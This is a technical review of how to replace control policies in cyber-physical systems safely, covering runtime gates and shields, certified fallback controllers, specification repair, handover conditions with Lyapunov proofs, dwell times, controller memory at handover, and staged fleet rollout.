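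The probability of breaking the rule during a run is then at most the gate's error probabilities summed over all steps, plus the probability that the fallback's verification does not hold. This limit applies to every policy, even a malicious one that knows the true state of the system and every measurement error so far. Engineers can replace the policy during a run without changing the limit.

A common gate design breaks the first condition. The gate tests each proposed action separately, perhaps with a learned model or a batch of random simulations, and engineers calibrate the test to pass an unsafe action at most 5% of the time. Many modern planners propose another action after a rejection, or generate many candidates and use the best one that passes. In the paper's example, every available action is unsafe, and the gate tests each one with a separate noisy measurement. The policy submits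 actions until one passes, and the system executes that action. The table shows how likely the system is to execute an unsafe action.

| Actions tried | Tests always err together | Tests err independently | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

This can happen even if the policy is not malicious, because the gate could make a mistake each time the policy tries again.

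The remedy is to decide what is safe before looking at any proposal. The gate calculates every state the system could be in, given its measurements, and permits only actions that are viable in all of them. Suppose the vehicle's distance sensor reads 25 m and is accurate to within 0.5 m. The true distance could be as little as 24.5 m, which is below the 24.8 m threshold for 12 m/s, so the gate hands control to the fallback. Proposing fifty versions of the same action would not improve the policy's chances, because the gate would check them all against the same distance. If the gate applies a fixed calculation, it adds no risk of its own, and the remaining statistical risk is that the true state lies outside the estimated range.

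That range has to cover all the measurements together. Wan and colleagues point out that if each of a system's 13 independent measurements has a range that is right 95% of the time, all 13 ranges are right at once only 51% of the time.

The paper also proves a limit that no gate can avoid. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let a be the probability that the gate permits an unsafe action in the dangerous situation, b the probability that it refuses the safe action in the harmless one, and d a measure of how well the gate's data distinguish the two, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

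a + b + d ≥ 1

For example, holding speed at a certain distance may be safe with sound brakes but unsafe with worn ones. If the gate's data are the same in both cases, d is 0, and a gate that permits the action at most 1% of the time with worn brakes can permit it at most 1% of the time with sound ones. A brake test before the trip would distinguish the two cases. Without one, the gate has to treat every vehicle as if its brakes were worn.

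Engineers can therefore replace the policy freely only while the gate, the fallback and the rule stay the same. An amendment changes at least the rule, so engineers have to verify the gate and fallback again for the new rule. After that, they can replace the policy freely until the next amendment. The decision modules that check a fixed formula or a complete plan already work as the paper requires, provided they allow for sensor error. The warning matters most for gates that use learned or random tests, which engineers may prefer for policies too complex for a formula.

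### Rules that allow a small risk

Some specifications permit harm with a small probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee every such specification and leave unchanged every policy that satisfies it.

The proof uses a small example. Suppose the rule permits harm in at most half of all runs, and the system is equally likely to reach either of two places. In each place, the policy can choose a safe action or a harmful one. A policy obeys the rule if it chooses the harmful action in only one place, but it causes harm every time if it does so in both. The shield has information only about the place the system has reached, not about what the policy would have done in the other. To guarantee the rule, it has to block the harmful action in at least one place, and it then interferes with a policy that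 obeys the rule by choosing the harmful action only there.

A widely used alternative is a shield that blocks an action only if its probability of harm exceeds the lowest achievable probability by more than a fixed factor. Heck and colleagues show that this does not guarantee that the policy follows the rule, because it can take several individually acceptable risks whose total exceeds the limit. They also build shields that do guarantee this by tracking each run's history.

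If engineers replace the policy or the shield during a run, they have to transfer the record of the run so far along with control. Suppose the rule allows a 1% risk per trip, and the old policy has already used 0.8% when the new one takes over. If the new shield starts without that record, it may allow another 1%.

### Shields that follow a changing rule

If engineers have to rebuild a gate after every amendment, it may not be ready in time. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do most of the computation for a gate, which the paper calls a shield, in advance. Engineers list the basic rules that might apply, such as "avoid this square of the map", and compute one shield for each. When the system learns which rules are in force, a program combines the shields for those rules.

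The program first keeps only the actions that every matching shield permits, which can leave dead ends. Suppose a robot that cannot stop or turn back reaches a T-junction. The shield for an obstacle on the left permits only a right turn, and the shield for an obstacle on the right permits only a left turn, so no action satisfies both. The program therefore removes the junction from the combined shield's certified set and forbids any action that might lead to it. Forbidding those actions may create new dead ends, so the program repeats the step until none are left.

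The method works because each prepared shield permits every action that is safe under its own rule, so combining the shields cannot discard an action that is safe under all the rules together.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. On the coarsest map, the area around the robot has 400 squares, and any combination of them may contain obstacles. Preparing a shield for every combination would take 2⁴⁰⁰ computations, whereas this method takes 400. Preparation took 3 to 19 minutes on a personal computer, depending on how finely the team divided the map. Combining the shields during operation took, on average, from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step. This was up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch. However, the robot's model has steps of 0.1 s, so an adaptation that takes seconds would arrive many steps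 late on a real robot.

To change shields safely, the robot treats everything beyond its sensors' range as forbidden. If its current state lies outside the new shield's certified set, it keeps using the old shield. The old shield remains safe because it keeps the robot inside an area the sensors have already shown to be clear, and the proof assumes obstacles do not move.

An agreed amendment can break this argument by forbidding an area that was previously allowed. The old shield then protects the robot only from the old dangers, and the system has to follow a transition requirement until the new shield can take over. The method also covers only amendments that activate restrictions engineers anticipated, such as closing one of several mapped zones. It guarantees only safety, and the simulated robot sometimes got permanently stuck.

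### Repairing a specification during operation

Sometimes a specification becomes impossible to satisfy because the surroundings have changed. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) presents a method that rewrites the specification automatically. It uses GR(1), the restricted class of specifications that also appears in the work on bridge controllers. Each specification lists assumptions about the surroundings and the guarantees the system must provide if those assumptions hold.

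A monitor checks the assumptions while the system runs. If one is false, the system pauses the policy, and a learning program weakens the assumption until it fits what happened. A synthesis program then checks whether any policy could still provide all the guarantees. If none could, the learning program also weakens the guarantees, using examples of how the environment could force a failure. Finally, the synthesis program builds a new shield.

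One test uses a pump that has to run when the water in a mine is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, the system dropped that assumption and required pumping only when there was no methane. Over ten training runs with different random seeds, policies with the repaired shield always obeyed the repaired rule in the changed mine, while policies with a shield built for the original specification never did. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also obeyed the rule, but it scored worse on costs such as electricity.

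In a second test, a submarine in the video game *Seaquest* began to use oxygen twice as fast as the specification assumed. The repair kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen but dropped two of its duties to rescue divers. The submarine then obeyed the oxygen rule in every evaluation run. With a shield that relied on the old oxygen model, it obeyed the rule in only about 1% of runs.

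These results show that the repaired shields enforce the repaired rules, but not that those rules are acceptable. In the mine, the repair depended on the team's judgement that an explosion was worse than a flood. When people have formally agreed on a new rule, a program that weakens it changes what they agreed to. During a switchover, it is safer to treat an automatic repair as a proposal. The fallback can keep the system safe until someone with the authority to change the rule accepts or rejects the proposal.

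Georgescu and colleagues also warn that the repeated exchange between the learning and synthesis programs could become a bottleneck for large specifications or frequent repairs. Some assumptions also cannot be checked at any particular moment. For example, the mine specification assumes that the methane will eventually clear for two steps in a row. If it has not cleared after a week, the monitor can warn the operators, but the assumption might still turn out to be true.

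### Proofs with unproved assumptions

A proof can be complete except for an assumption about the real world that mathematics can't settle, such as that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² of deceleration. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives a monitor for such assumptions from the verified model. The monitor is a formula that compares the measurements before and after each control step. For a vehicle at full braking, for example, the formula could require the speed to fall by at least 0.4 m/s every 0.1 s until the vehicle stops. While the formula is true, the real vehicle behaves as the model allows, so the safety proof applies to it. ModelPlex proves that the formula follows from the model, which avoids the risk of an engineer writing the wrong check by hand.

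If the formula becomes false, the fallback has to take over, and this works only if the fallback does not depend on the same assumption. Suppose the vehicle starts full braking at 12 m/s, 24.8 m from the obstacle, and its worn brakes deliver only 3 m/s². The monitor detects the problem within a tenth of a second, but the vehicle has nothing stronger than full braking and stops less than a metre from the obstacle. A monitor is more useful if only the main policy depends on the assumption. For example, the new policy's proof might assume that a map of the lanes is correct, while the fallback needs only the brakes and the distance sensor.

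A monitor can stand in for the missing part of a proof if that part is a fact that sensors can check early enough, but not if it is a gap in the reasoning, such as an unproved claim about every output of a neural network. For such a gap, engineers still need a decision module to check each output as the policy produces it.

### Extending the certified set during use

A proof can also be complete but cover only a few states. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of states where the fallback is certified and enlarge that set as the main policy tries to leave it. The first version, presented at the SPIN conference in 2023, could only enlarge the set. The 2025 version can also repair the fallback.

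In a simple example, the rule requires a quantity x to stay between −3 and 8, and the main policy tries to keep x as high as possible. Engineers have initially proved the fallback safe only for x between −1 and 2. The main policy then proposes a command that would raise x to 4. The program proves that the fallback would bring x back down from there and adds the states up to 4 to the certified set. Later, the main policy proposes raising x to 6. From there, the fallback would let x rise past 8, so the proof fails. The program searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back to the certified set, and finds that two "down" commands are enough. After another repair, the certified set extends to 8.

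Each extension is a full proof that the fallback is safe in a limited set of states, so the main policy can remain unproved. After an amendment, engineers could use the method by proving the new fallback safe in the most common states first and adding others as needed. The main policy could start running before they finished the whole certified set.

The team tested the method with a simulated racing car on models of two Formula 1 circuits. The fallback steers the car to the centre of the track and stops it. Computing the initial certified set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Each later proof took less than a second, and a check that needed no new proof took about 10 ms. The first lap required many proofs, and the number settled at about 40 per lap. Later laps still needed new proofs because the car never followed exactly the same path twice.

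To avoid proving one point at a time, the program tries to prove a small region around each new state. Wider regions require fewer extensions, but more of the attempted proofs fail, so the fallback takes over more often. With the smallest regions tested, the program made 2,945 extensions in 15,000 control cycles, and the fallback took over 123 times. With regions four times as wide, it made 803 extensions, and the fallback took over 268 times.

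Repairing the fallback was much slower. Simulating ten laps with repairs took 4 hours on one circuit and 18 hours on the other, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before using the system. Even a proof that takes less than a second may be too slow for a fast vehicle or a small onboard computer. The team therefore lets the fallback act immediately, and computes the proof separately and saves the result for next time. Safety never depends on finishing a proof in time, although the main policy may have to wait for one.

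The method can also handle some duties with deadlines. In a test with two connected water tanks, the rule required the second tank to refill to 0.3 m within 30 time units whenever its level fell below 0.12 m. One main policy never added water, so the fallback stepped in just before each deadline became impossible to meet. This partly solves the problem of unfinished duties, but engineers have to write each deadline into the rule.

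The tests used simplified models. The racing car, for instance, could change speed instantly and had only 36 possible headings. If a real vehicle's brakes wear, every stored extension that relied on the old braking figure must be deleted, but the program has no step for doing this.

### Retraining the policy behind the fallback

Phan and colleagues had already used the time under the fallback's control to improve the main policy, which is a neural network in their Neural Simplex Architecture. After a takeover, the network runs in shadow mode, where it keeps proposing actions but the system does not carry them out. A simulator predicts what each action would have done, and a training program penalises those from which the fallback could not recover. The network regains control once it meets a separate condition.

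In a test of this method, a simulated rover had to reach a target among fixed obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 training updates. In 1,000 runs without the fallback, each from a new starting position, this training reduced the number with a dangerous action from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because they did not concentrate on the situations in which the network had failed.

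For the artificial pancreas, the team deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test, the original network made a dangerous proposal in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network made none.

The rover still had eight failures after retraining, so the fallback has to stay. The network improved, but nobody proved anything about it. Retraining can even delay a proof, because a proof applies to only one version of a policy and every update creates a new one. Engineers trying to verify the new policy should freeze the version they are working on and retrain a separate copy.

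Phan and colleagues also found that a policy can come to depend on its gate. They trained some networks to balance a pendulum while a filter replaced each dangerous action with a safe one, and the networks learned only from the replacements. Without the filter, these networks proposed a dangerous action in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that were penalized for dangerous proposals made none. A policy trained only behind a gate may therefore look safe in operation but be unsafe without the gate.

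### Ending the interim arrangement

How long an interim arrangement can last depends on what its guarantee leaves out. A hovering drone has to land before its battery runs out. The old policy with restrictions can continue until its unfinished duties become urgent. Without restrictions, it can continue only while people accept the risk that led to the amendment.

A statistical guarantee can also expire. Suppose a gate has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each check and checks ten times a second. At 36,000 checks an hour, the limit on the probability of an error grows by 3.6 percentage points for every hour of driving. After 28 hours it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Wan and colleagues recommend a state estimate that is reliable for a whole period, which gives one limit for that period. Engineers then have to choose the period in advance and recalculate to extend it.

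The arrangement should end when the proof is complete for the exact version of the policy that will run, engineers have checked the proof's world model against the real system, and the system is in a state that permits a handover. A long period without accidents is not enough, because the gate may have prevented them. The number of times the gate intervened is better evidence about the policy, but evidence from use cannot replace the proof. If engineers working on the proof find a case in which the policy fails, they can keep the policy in service behind the gate while they correct it, provided the gate blocks that failure.

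The interim guarantee no longer applies if measurements stop matching the model, checks miss their deadlines, or the policy bypasses the gate. The system should then end the arrangement early and switch to the fallback. If the fallback relies on the same faulty part, a person should take over instead.

Without a deadline, a temporary arrangement can easily become permanent. Once the system is running safely, the unfinished proof becomes less urgent, and the people who understood it may move to other work. Some designs also have no automatic way to reverse the change. Phan and colleagues note that the original Simplex architecture kept a main policy disabled after an unrecoverable action until somebody re-enabled it by hand. The GR(1) repair method can keep or weaken a specification but never strengthen it, so it would not restore the submarine's duties to the divers if oxygen use returned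 to normal.

Engineers can reduce this risk by recording who is responsible for ending the arrangement, when it expires, and what the system will do then. Expiry should never let an unproved policy run without the gate. When the arrangement expires, a delivery vehicle could return to its depot and wait. A hospital system that cannot stop would need a review early enough to extend the arrangement or prepare another one before the expiry date.

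Engineers may reasonably keep the gate permanently if they decide that proving the new policy is not worth the effort, but they should then assess the arrangement as a permanent design. For example, a fallback meant for rare emergencies may be making every stop, in which case the brakes will need inspection far more often.

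## Handing control from the old policy to the new one

The new policy's completed proof covers only the states in its certified set, so the system must reach one of those states before the new policy takes over. Engineers write a handover condition, which a computer tests while the old policy runs, and prove that control can pass safely whenever the condition is true. If the new policy has already been running behind a gate, engineers need the same test before they remove the gate.

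### Hybrid systems

When one policy hands control to another, the switch is instant, while physical quantities such as a vehicle's speed change smoothly. Engineers call a system that combines smooth change with sudden switches a hybrid system. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Lin and Antsaklis, 2009) gives the example of an air-conditioned room, where the temperature follows the laws of heat while the air conditioner switches on and off according to a rule. A model of a hybrid system lists its modes (here, each policy is a mode), the equations of motion in each mode, and the conditions for jumping from one mode to another.

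Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, measure how far a system is from its target, where both are zero. Their rates of change, x₁′ and x₂′, depend on the policy:

- old policy: x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂′ = −100x₁ − x₂
- new policy: x₁′ = −x₁ + 100x₂ and x₂′ = −10x₁ − x₂

In matrix form, these are A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1] and A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1]. Under either policy, the system spirals towards the target and makes a quarter turn about every 0.05 s.

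Each policy has a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that also served to certify the drone's fallback:

- V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² for the old policy
- V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² for the new policy

Under the old policy, V₁ changes at the rate −2V₁, so it falls to a tenth of its value in ln(10)/2 = 1.15 s. V₂ does the same under the new policy. If the certified sets are V₁ ≤ 10 for the old policy and V₂ ≤ 10 for the new one, both are ellipses around the target. The old policy's set extends to 1 in the x₁ direction and 3.2 in the x₂ direction, and the new policy's set has these two extents swapped.

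### Four proofs for one handover

For a single planned handover, engineers have to prove four things:

1. The old policy keeps the system inside the old certified set.
2. Every state that satisfies the handover condition is in the new certified set.
3. The new policy keeps the system inside the new certified set.
4. The old policy eventually brings the system to a state that satisfies the handover condition.

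In the example, control can pass to the new policy once V₁ ≤ 1. Each Lyapunov function keeps falling under its own policy, so a state that starts in a policy's certified set stays there while that policy runs. Any state with V₁ ≤ 1 is in the new certified set, because 10V₁ − V₂ = 99x₁² is never negative and V₂ is therefore at most 10. The old policy keeps reducing V₁, so it brings the state from V₁ = 10 to V₁ ≤ 1 in at most 1.15 s.

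A handover condition keeps the old policy in control until the system reaches a state that suits the new policy, so the new policy does not have to suit every state that the old policy can reach.

If engineers can't prove that the system will reach the switching condition, it stays safe under the old policy but may never switch to the new one. For example, a steady disturbance might keep V₁ from falling below 1.5. The braking vehicle has a similar problem, since its stopping gap is 3.5 m and never reaches 5 m under the old policy.

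A looser condition permits an earlier handover but may be harder to use. The computer could test V₂ ≤ 10 directly instead of V₁ ≤ 1. From V₁ = 10, the spiral enters that region within 0.08 s, but at first it stays there for only about 0.02 s at a time. A computer that checks every 0.1 s could miss these moments, or the system could leave the region between the check and the handover. Once V₁ ≤ 1 becomes true, it stays true under the old policy, so a late handover is still safe.

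### One invariant for the whole run

Engineers can combine the first three proofs into one. In Platzer's logic, they describe the switchover as a program that repeats any of these steps, in any order and any number of times:

- If the mode is "old", follow the old policy for some length of time.
- If the mode is "old" and V₁ ≤ 1, change the mode to "new".
- If the mode is "new", follow the new policy for some length of time.

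They then propose an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step:

(mode = old → V₁ ≤ 10) ∧ (mode = new → V₂ ≤ 10)

The proof that each step preserves the invariant has three cases, one for each step, which are the first three proofs in the list. If each certified set also lies within the rule in force at the time, the system is safe throughout. The program permits a handover whenever V₁ ≤ 1 but never forces one, so the result does not depend on when the handover happens. We need a separate proof that the old policy eventually reaches V₁ ≤ 1, because the invariant only establishes what is always true.

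KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can check such proofs. *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic* (2021) adds an editor in which engineers describe the modes and the switches between them. The prover then generates the program and a statement of stability. For several kinds of switching, it also automates the stability proof once engineers supply candidate Lyapunov functions. However, for one system with timed switching, the prover took 256.9 seconds to prove stability and could not complete the proof that the system approaches its target.

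### Why repeated switching is different

Suppose the system starts at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, and the two policies alternate every quarter turn, beginning with the old one. The old policy takes the system to x₂ = −3.0, the new policy then takes it to x₁ = −9.1, and the old policy takes it to x₂ = 27. Each policy swings the system out along the long axis of its own ellipse, which multiplies the distance from the target by √10, while the damping removes only about 5%. The distance therefore roughly triples every quarter turn. After ten quarter turns, or half a second, it is about 60,000 times as large.

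Each policy still reduces its own Lyapunov function, but it can increase the other policy's. When the old policy takes the system from x₁ = 1 to x₂ = −3.0, V₁ falls from 10 to 9.1 while V₂ rises from 1 to 91.

Engineers can prevent this growth with a minimum dwell time, the shortest time that a policy must stay in control before the next switch. At a switch, the incoming policy's Lyapunov function can be at most 10 times the outgoing policy's. It then falls in proportion to e^(−2t). If each policy runs for at least a time τ, the active function changes from one switch to the next by a factor of at most

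10 × e^(−2τ)

This is less than 1 when τ is greater than ln(10)/2, about 1.15 s. If every policy runs for longer than that, the distance from the target eventually shrinks to zero, however many switches there are.

If each Lyapunov function V decays at a rate of at least 2λV, and a switch multiplies the active function's value by at most μ, the minimum dwell time is ln(μ)/(2λ). *Switched Systems as Hybrid Programs* (2021) uses the same idea to verify stability in KeYmaera X for two systems that switch at most once every 3 time units, a dwell time that is safe but not the shortest possible.

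A single planned handover does not need a minimum dwell time, because it can multiply the active function by 10 only once, and the condition V₁ ≤ 1 already allows for that. But a rollback is a second switch, and it may come soon after the first.

Suppose the handover happens at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 10. A quarter turn later, the system is at x₁ = 3.0, x₂ = 0. This state is inside the new policy's certified set, but V₁ is about 91, above the old policy's limit of 10. If operators roll back at that moment, the old policy starts in a state its proof does not cover. To roll back safely, they have to wait until V₂ ≤ 1, which takes up to 1.15 s. If the new policy fails during that wait, the fallback has to take over.

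Another solution is to wait longer before the handover. If the handover requires V₁ ≤ 0.1, V₂ starts at no more than 1 and then only falls, so V₁ never exceeds 10 as long as the new policy behaves as proved. The old policy could then safely take back control at any time. From V₁ = 10, reaching this stricter condition takes up to 2.3 s instead of 1.15 s. The extra wait is usually worthwhile for a policy that has never controlled the real system.

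### Switching without a fixed wait

A fixed dwell time can keep a badly performing policy in control for too long. Hespanha and Morse (1999) point out in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that the state of a nonlinear system can then grow without limit before the dwell time ends.

They instead limit the average rate of switching. In any period of length t, the number of switches may be at most

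N₀ + t/τ

The number τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, allows some switches to follow each other quickly. Hespanha and Morse prove that if every policy in the set is stable by itself, a long enough average dwell time keeps the switched system stable for any chatter bound. Their theorem covers linear systems, and they extend it to nonlinear systems whose Lyapunov functions meet similar conditions.

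In the example, the average dwell time also has to exceed 1.15 s. With τ = 1.5 s and N₀ = 2, the product of all the increases and decreases gives the bound

active function ≤ 100 × e^(−0.46t) × its starting value

The system therefore approaches the target in the long run, but two switches in quick succession could first multiply the active function by 100. To stay within a limit of 10, the function's value has to start at 0.1 or below, which matches the stricter handover condition. An average dwell time alone doesn't guarantee safety, so engineers also need to check that the system stays in the certified sets during the temporary increase.

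Hespanha and Morse also show how an automatic supervisor can maintain an average dwell time without a timer. The supervisor scores each policy on recent prediction errors and switches only if another policy's score is better by a set proportion, h. This margin is a form of hysteresis, like the stricter return condition that stopped the braking vehicle's controllers from chattering. With m policies, it produces an average dwell time of ln(1 + h)/(2λm), where λ determines how fast old errors lose weight. For two policies, with λ = 0.1 per second and h = 0.5, the average dwell time is about 1 s.

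If both policies share a common Lyapunov function, one that falls under either policy, engineers don't need to limit switching. Suppose the new policy differed from the old one only in making the state turn twice as fast, with x₁′ = −x₁ + 20x₂ and x₂′ = −200x₁ − x₂. V₁ would then fall at the same rate under both policies, and control could pass between them at any time. Lin and Antsaklis report that a common function always exists for linear systems that remain stable under every pattern of switching. But it may not be a simple quadratic formula like V₁, so a search limited to such formulas can fail even when switching is harmless.

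The original pair has no common Lyapunov function, since one pattern of switching makes the distance grow. Engineers can instead use multiple Lyapunov functions, one for each policy. Branicky's *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (1993) gives a condition for using them, and his *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (1998) develops the method. Whenever a policy takes control, its function must have a lower value than when that policy last gave up control. A system that starts close to its target then stays close, but the condition does not guarantee that it reaches the target.

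Lin and Antsaklis also describe a stricter version, which allows a switch only when the incoming function is no higher than the outgoing one. In the example, V₂ ≤ V₁ when |x₂| ≤ |x₁|, so the new policy may take over only in those states, and the old policy may take back control only where |x₁| ≤ |x₂|. The active function then never rises, so the system stays in the active policy's certified set and approaches the target. Operators would wait at most 0.08 s for a chance to roll back, rather than up to 1.15 s. But that chance may last only 0.02 s, so this method needs fast, accurate measurements.

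### When the certified sets do not meet

If no state meets the conditions of both proofs, or the old policy never reaches such a state, engineers can add intermediate policies. *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, 1999) presents such a method for a robot that hits a ping-pong ball with a paddle.

Each policy can be compared to a funnel. The wide opening is the set of states from which the policy works, and the narrow end is its goal. One policy "prepares" another if its goal lies inside the other's opening. Starting from the policy that achieves the final goal, a program finds every policy that prepares it, then every policy that prepares those, and so on. During operation, the computer checks the policies in order, starting with the one closest to the final goal, and activates the first whose opening contains the current state.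 If every opening excludes states that lead to an obstacle, the whole sequence avoids the obstacle.

The robot had to bring a thrown ball over a beam and leave it resting on the paddle. The juggling policy keeps the ball bouncing. The palming policy holds the ball on the paddle, but it works only if the ball is already almost at rest. Juggling therefore does not prepare palming. The team added a catching policy, which starts with a bouncing ball and removes most of its energy. Juggling prepares catching, and catching prepares palming. The full sequence had 11 policies.

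Suppose an amendment closes the drone's corridor, which covers sideways positions from −2 m to 2 m, and opens one 5 m to the right, from 3 m to 7 m. The drone's best certified ellipse reaches about 1.9 m from its target when the drone is at rest, so a policy centred on 5 m cannot take over directly from one centred on 0 m. Two intermediate policies, with targets at 1.67 m and 3.33 m, make the handover possible because each target is inside the next policy's certified set. The transition requirement must allow the drone to enter the strip between the corridors.

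The braking vehicle's stop and reverse is a sequence of this kind. A bridge controller serves the same purpose in systems that move between discrete states.

Sequential composition recovers well from disturbances because it has no fixed plan. If something knocks the ball backwards, the robot activates an earlier policy and tries again. During a switchover, returning to an earlier policy could be a mistake. If a gust blew the drone back into the old corridor after it had closed, the old policy would keep the drone there. The computer therefore has to record the stage of the switchover and activate only policies that the rules permit at that stage.

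The method also depends on knowing each policy's opening, the set of states from which it succeeds. Burridge and colleagues had no formulas for these sets, so they estimated them from simulations and experiments. The simulated sets for crossing the beam did not match the real robot closely enough, and the team replaced most of them with measured ones. Noise sometimes took the ball outside every set, and catching caused most of the failures. An intermediate policy may run for only a few seconds in the system's lifetime, but it needs as much testing and proof as the policies before and after it.

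### The new policy's memory

The proofs so far cover only the physical system, but many policies also have internal memory, such as an estimate of the wind or a list of unfinished deliveries. A new policy can take over at a safe position and speed and still act dangerously because its memory is wrong. The handover condition and both certified sets therefore have to cover the memory too.

Suppose a steady crosswind accelerates the drone sideways at 1 m/s². The drone's policy commands an acceleration of −y − w − m, where y is the displacement from the centre line, w is the sideways velocity and m is a learned correction. The correction grows by 0.2 m/s² every second for each metre of displacement. The old policy has learned m = 1, which cancels the wind, and is holding the drone on the centre line.

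If the new policy uses the same formula but starts with m = 0, the drone drifts about 1 m off the line in 3 seconds while the policy relearns the wind, using up all the room on the side with the scaffolding. Stale memory can be worse. If the new policy starts with a copy of m = 1 made before the wind reversed, the correction adds to the wind instead of cancelling it, and the drone drifts just over 2 m, outside even the original corridor.

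A common remedy is bumpless transfer, which sets the new policy's memory, m, so that its first command equals the old policy's last one. The computer copies m from the old policy if both use the same formula, and otherwise solves for it. For example, suppose the new policy commands −2y − 2w − m, the drone is 0.1 m off the line (y = 0.1) with no sideways velocity (w = 0), and the old policy's last command was −1.1 m/s². The new policy must then start with m = 0.9. The wind requires m = 1, so m still has to change by 0.1 after the handover, but the command does not jump when the policies switch.

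Hespanha and Morse's design instead prevents a jump by having each policy set how fast the command changes. An integrator after the switch adds up these changes to produce the command, so a handover can alter how the command is moving but not its current value.

A smooth handover can be unsafe. When the vehicle's rule changes at 12 m/s with a stopping gap of 3.5 m, the vehicle has to go straight from no braking to full braking. If the brakes come on gradually over half a second to avoid a jolt, it travels about 3 m further and stops only half a metre from the obstacle. Engineers should smooth a handover only if the system stays inside the certified set while the command changes.

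### The replacement procedure of 1995

The first Simplex design already included a procedure for loading the new policy's memory before a handover. Sha and colleagues warned that without this information, the new software could cause "undesirable transients" when it took control. They divided the replacement into four stages:

1. The system creates the new unit.
2. The new unit receives the current inputs and any stored information it needs, and begins computing. The system monitors its output but does not use it.
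3. A manager program waits until the output synchronises or settles.
4. The system turns off the old unit's output and turns on the new unit's.

After that, the system can delete the old unit. If engineers want to be able to roll back, they should instead keep the old unit and its memory up to date.

During the second stage, the new policy receives the results of the old policy's commands rather than its own, which can corrupt its memory. Suppose the old policy holds the drone 0.1 m from the new policy's target. The new policy keeps increasing its correction, but the displacement doesn't change because the system doesn't execute its commands. After a minute, m is wrong by 1.2 m/s², enough to send the drone about 1.2 m off course at the handover. The third stage should reveal the problem because the output keeps drifting.

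One solution is to freeze the memory. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021) switch a small racing car between groups of controllers in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*. One controller keeps a set distance from the car ahead and can learn a false correction when no car is there, so the system suspends that controller when its input is unsuitable. Freezing prevents false learning, but the memory goes out of date if conditions change, so the drone's correction would still need resetting at the handover.

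Comparing the two policies' outputs during the second stage can also reveal errors. Sha and colleagues note that different policies often produce similar commands when the system is far from its target, because any reasonable policy pushes hard towards it. Close to the target, a difference may be the improvement that engineers intended. Neither comparison shows how the system will respond once the new policy is in control, and in the switching example both policies would have looked normal.

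The right way to fill the memory depends on what it contains:

| Memory | Risk if empty | Risk if stale | How to fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | No basis for the first command | At 12 m/s, a position half a second old is 6 m wrong | Measure again |
| Learned wind correction | Drone drifts while relearning | Correction may add to the wind | Copy or recompute at the handover |
| Count of clear readings | One faulty reading may look like a clear road | Vehicle may set off too early | Start in the cautious state |
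| Unfinished duties | A request never gets an answer | Drone may repeat a finished delivery | Copy the current list |

After detecting an obstacle, Pearce and colleagues' car needs six clear readings in a row before it returns to full throttle. Its monitor normally starts in the "safe to drive" state. If a new copy of the monitor started that way just after the old one had detected an obstacle, a single false clear reading could keep the car at full throttle. Starting the new copy in the cautious state would cause at most a short delay.

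The system keeps moving while the memory is filled and the output settles, so the computer has to test the handover condition again immediately before the fourth stage, with current measurements and the memory that the new policy will use. If the condition is no longer true, the old policy stays in control until it is true again.

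## Releasing the new policy in stages

The proofs behind a handover apply to one vehicle at a time, and they hold only if everything they rely on is correct. If a fleet of 10,000 vehicles switches on the same day, one mistake puts all of them at risk. Engineers therefore release the new policy in stages, giving it to a growing share of the vehicles and checking the results before each increase.

### What can still be wrong after a proof

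The world model may be wrong, as it was for the vehicle with worn brakes.

The specification may also be wrong. For example, the 5 m margin might leave such a large gap in front of each vehicle that other drivers keep pulling into it. The policy would still meet the specification, but the people who wrote the specification did not foresee this.

Finally, engineers verify a mathematical description of the policy, but the vehicle runs a compiled program with a settings file, and these may not match the description. Somebody may have typed a margin of 0.5 m instead of 5 m, or an installation may have failed on a tenth of the fleet and left the old file in place. Comparing a digital fingerprint of each installed file with that of the approved file catches the failed installation, but not a typing error that is also in the approved file.

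Releasing the policy in stages limits the harm from undiscovered mistakes, because fewer people are exposed to them at first. But people near the first 100 vehicles face the same risk per hour as they would after a full release. The proof, the fallback and the decision module therefore have to justify the first stage without relying on the release plan.

### Replay, shadow running and real use

Engineers can run the new policy on recorded data before it controls anything. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night records 7.2 million hours of operation in 30 days, so replay covers far more situations than any early stage on the road. It can reveal software crashes, impossible commands and large disagreements with the old policy. Engineers can also test the world model against the recordings, which include the deceleration each vehicle achieved when it braked fully.

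A recorded drive does not change in response to the new policy. At 12 m/s, the new policy starts to brake 3 m earlier than the old one. From that point, the recording still shows the vehicle travelling at 12 m/s, so its later measurements differ from those the new policy would have received. Engineers can continue the scene in a simulator, but if the simulator uses the same world model as the proof, it repeats any mistake in that model.

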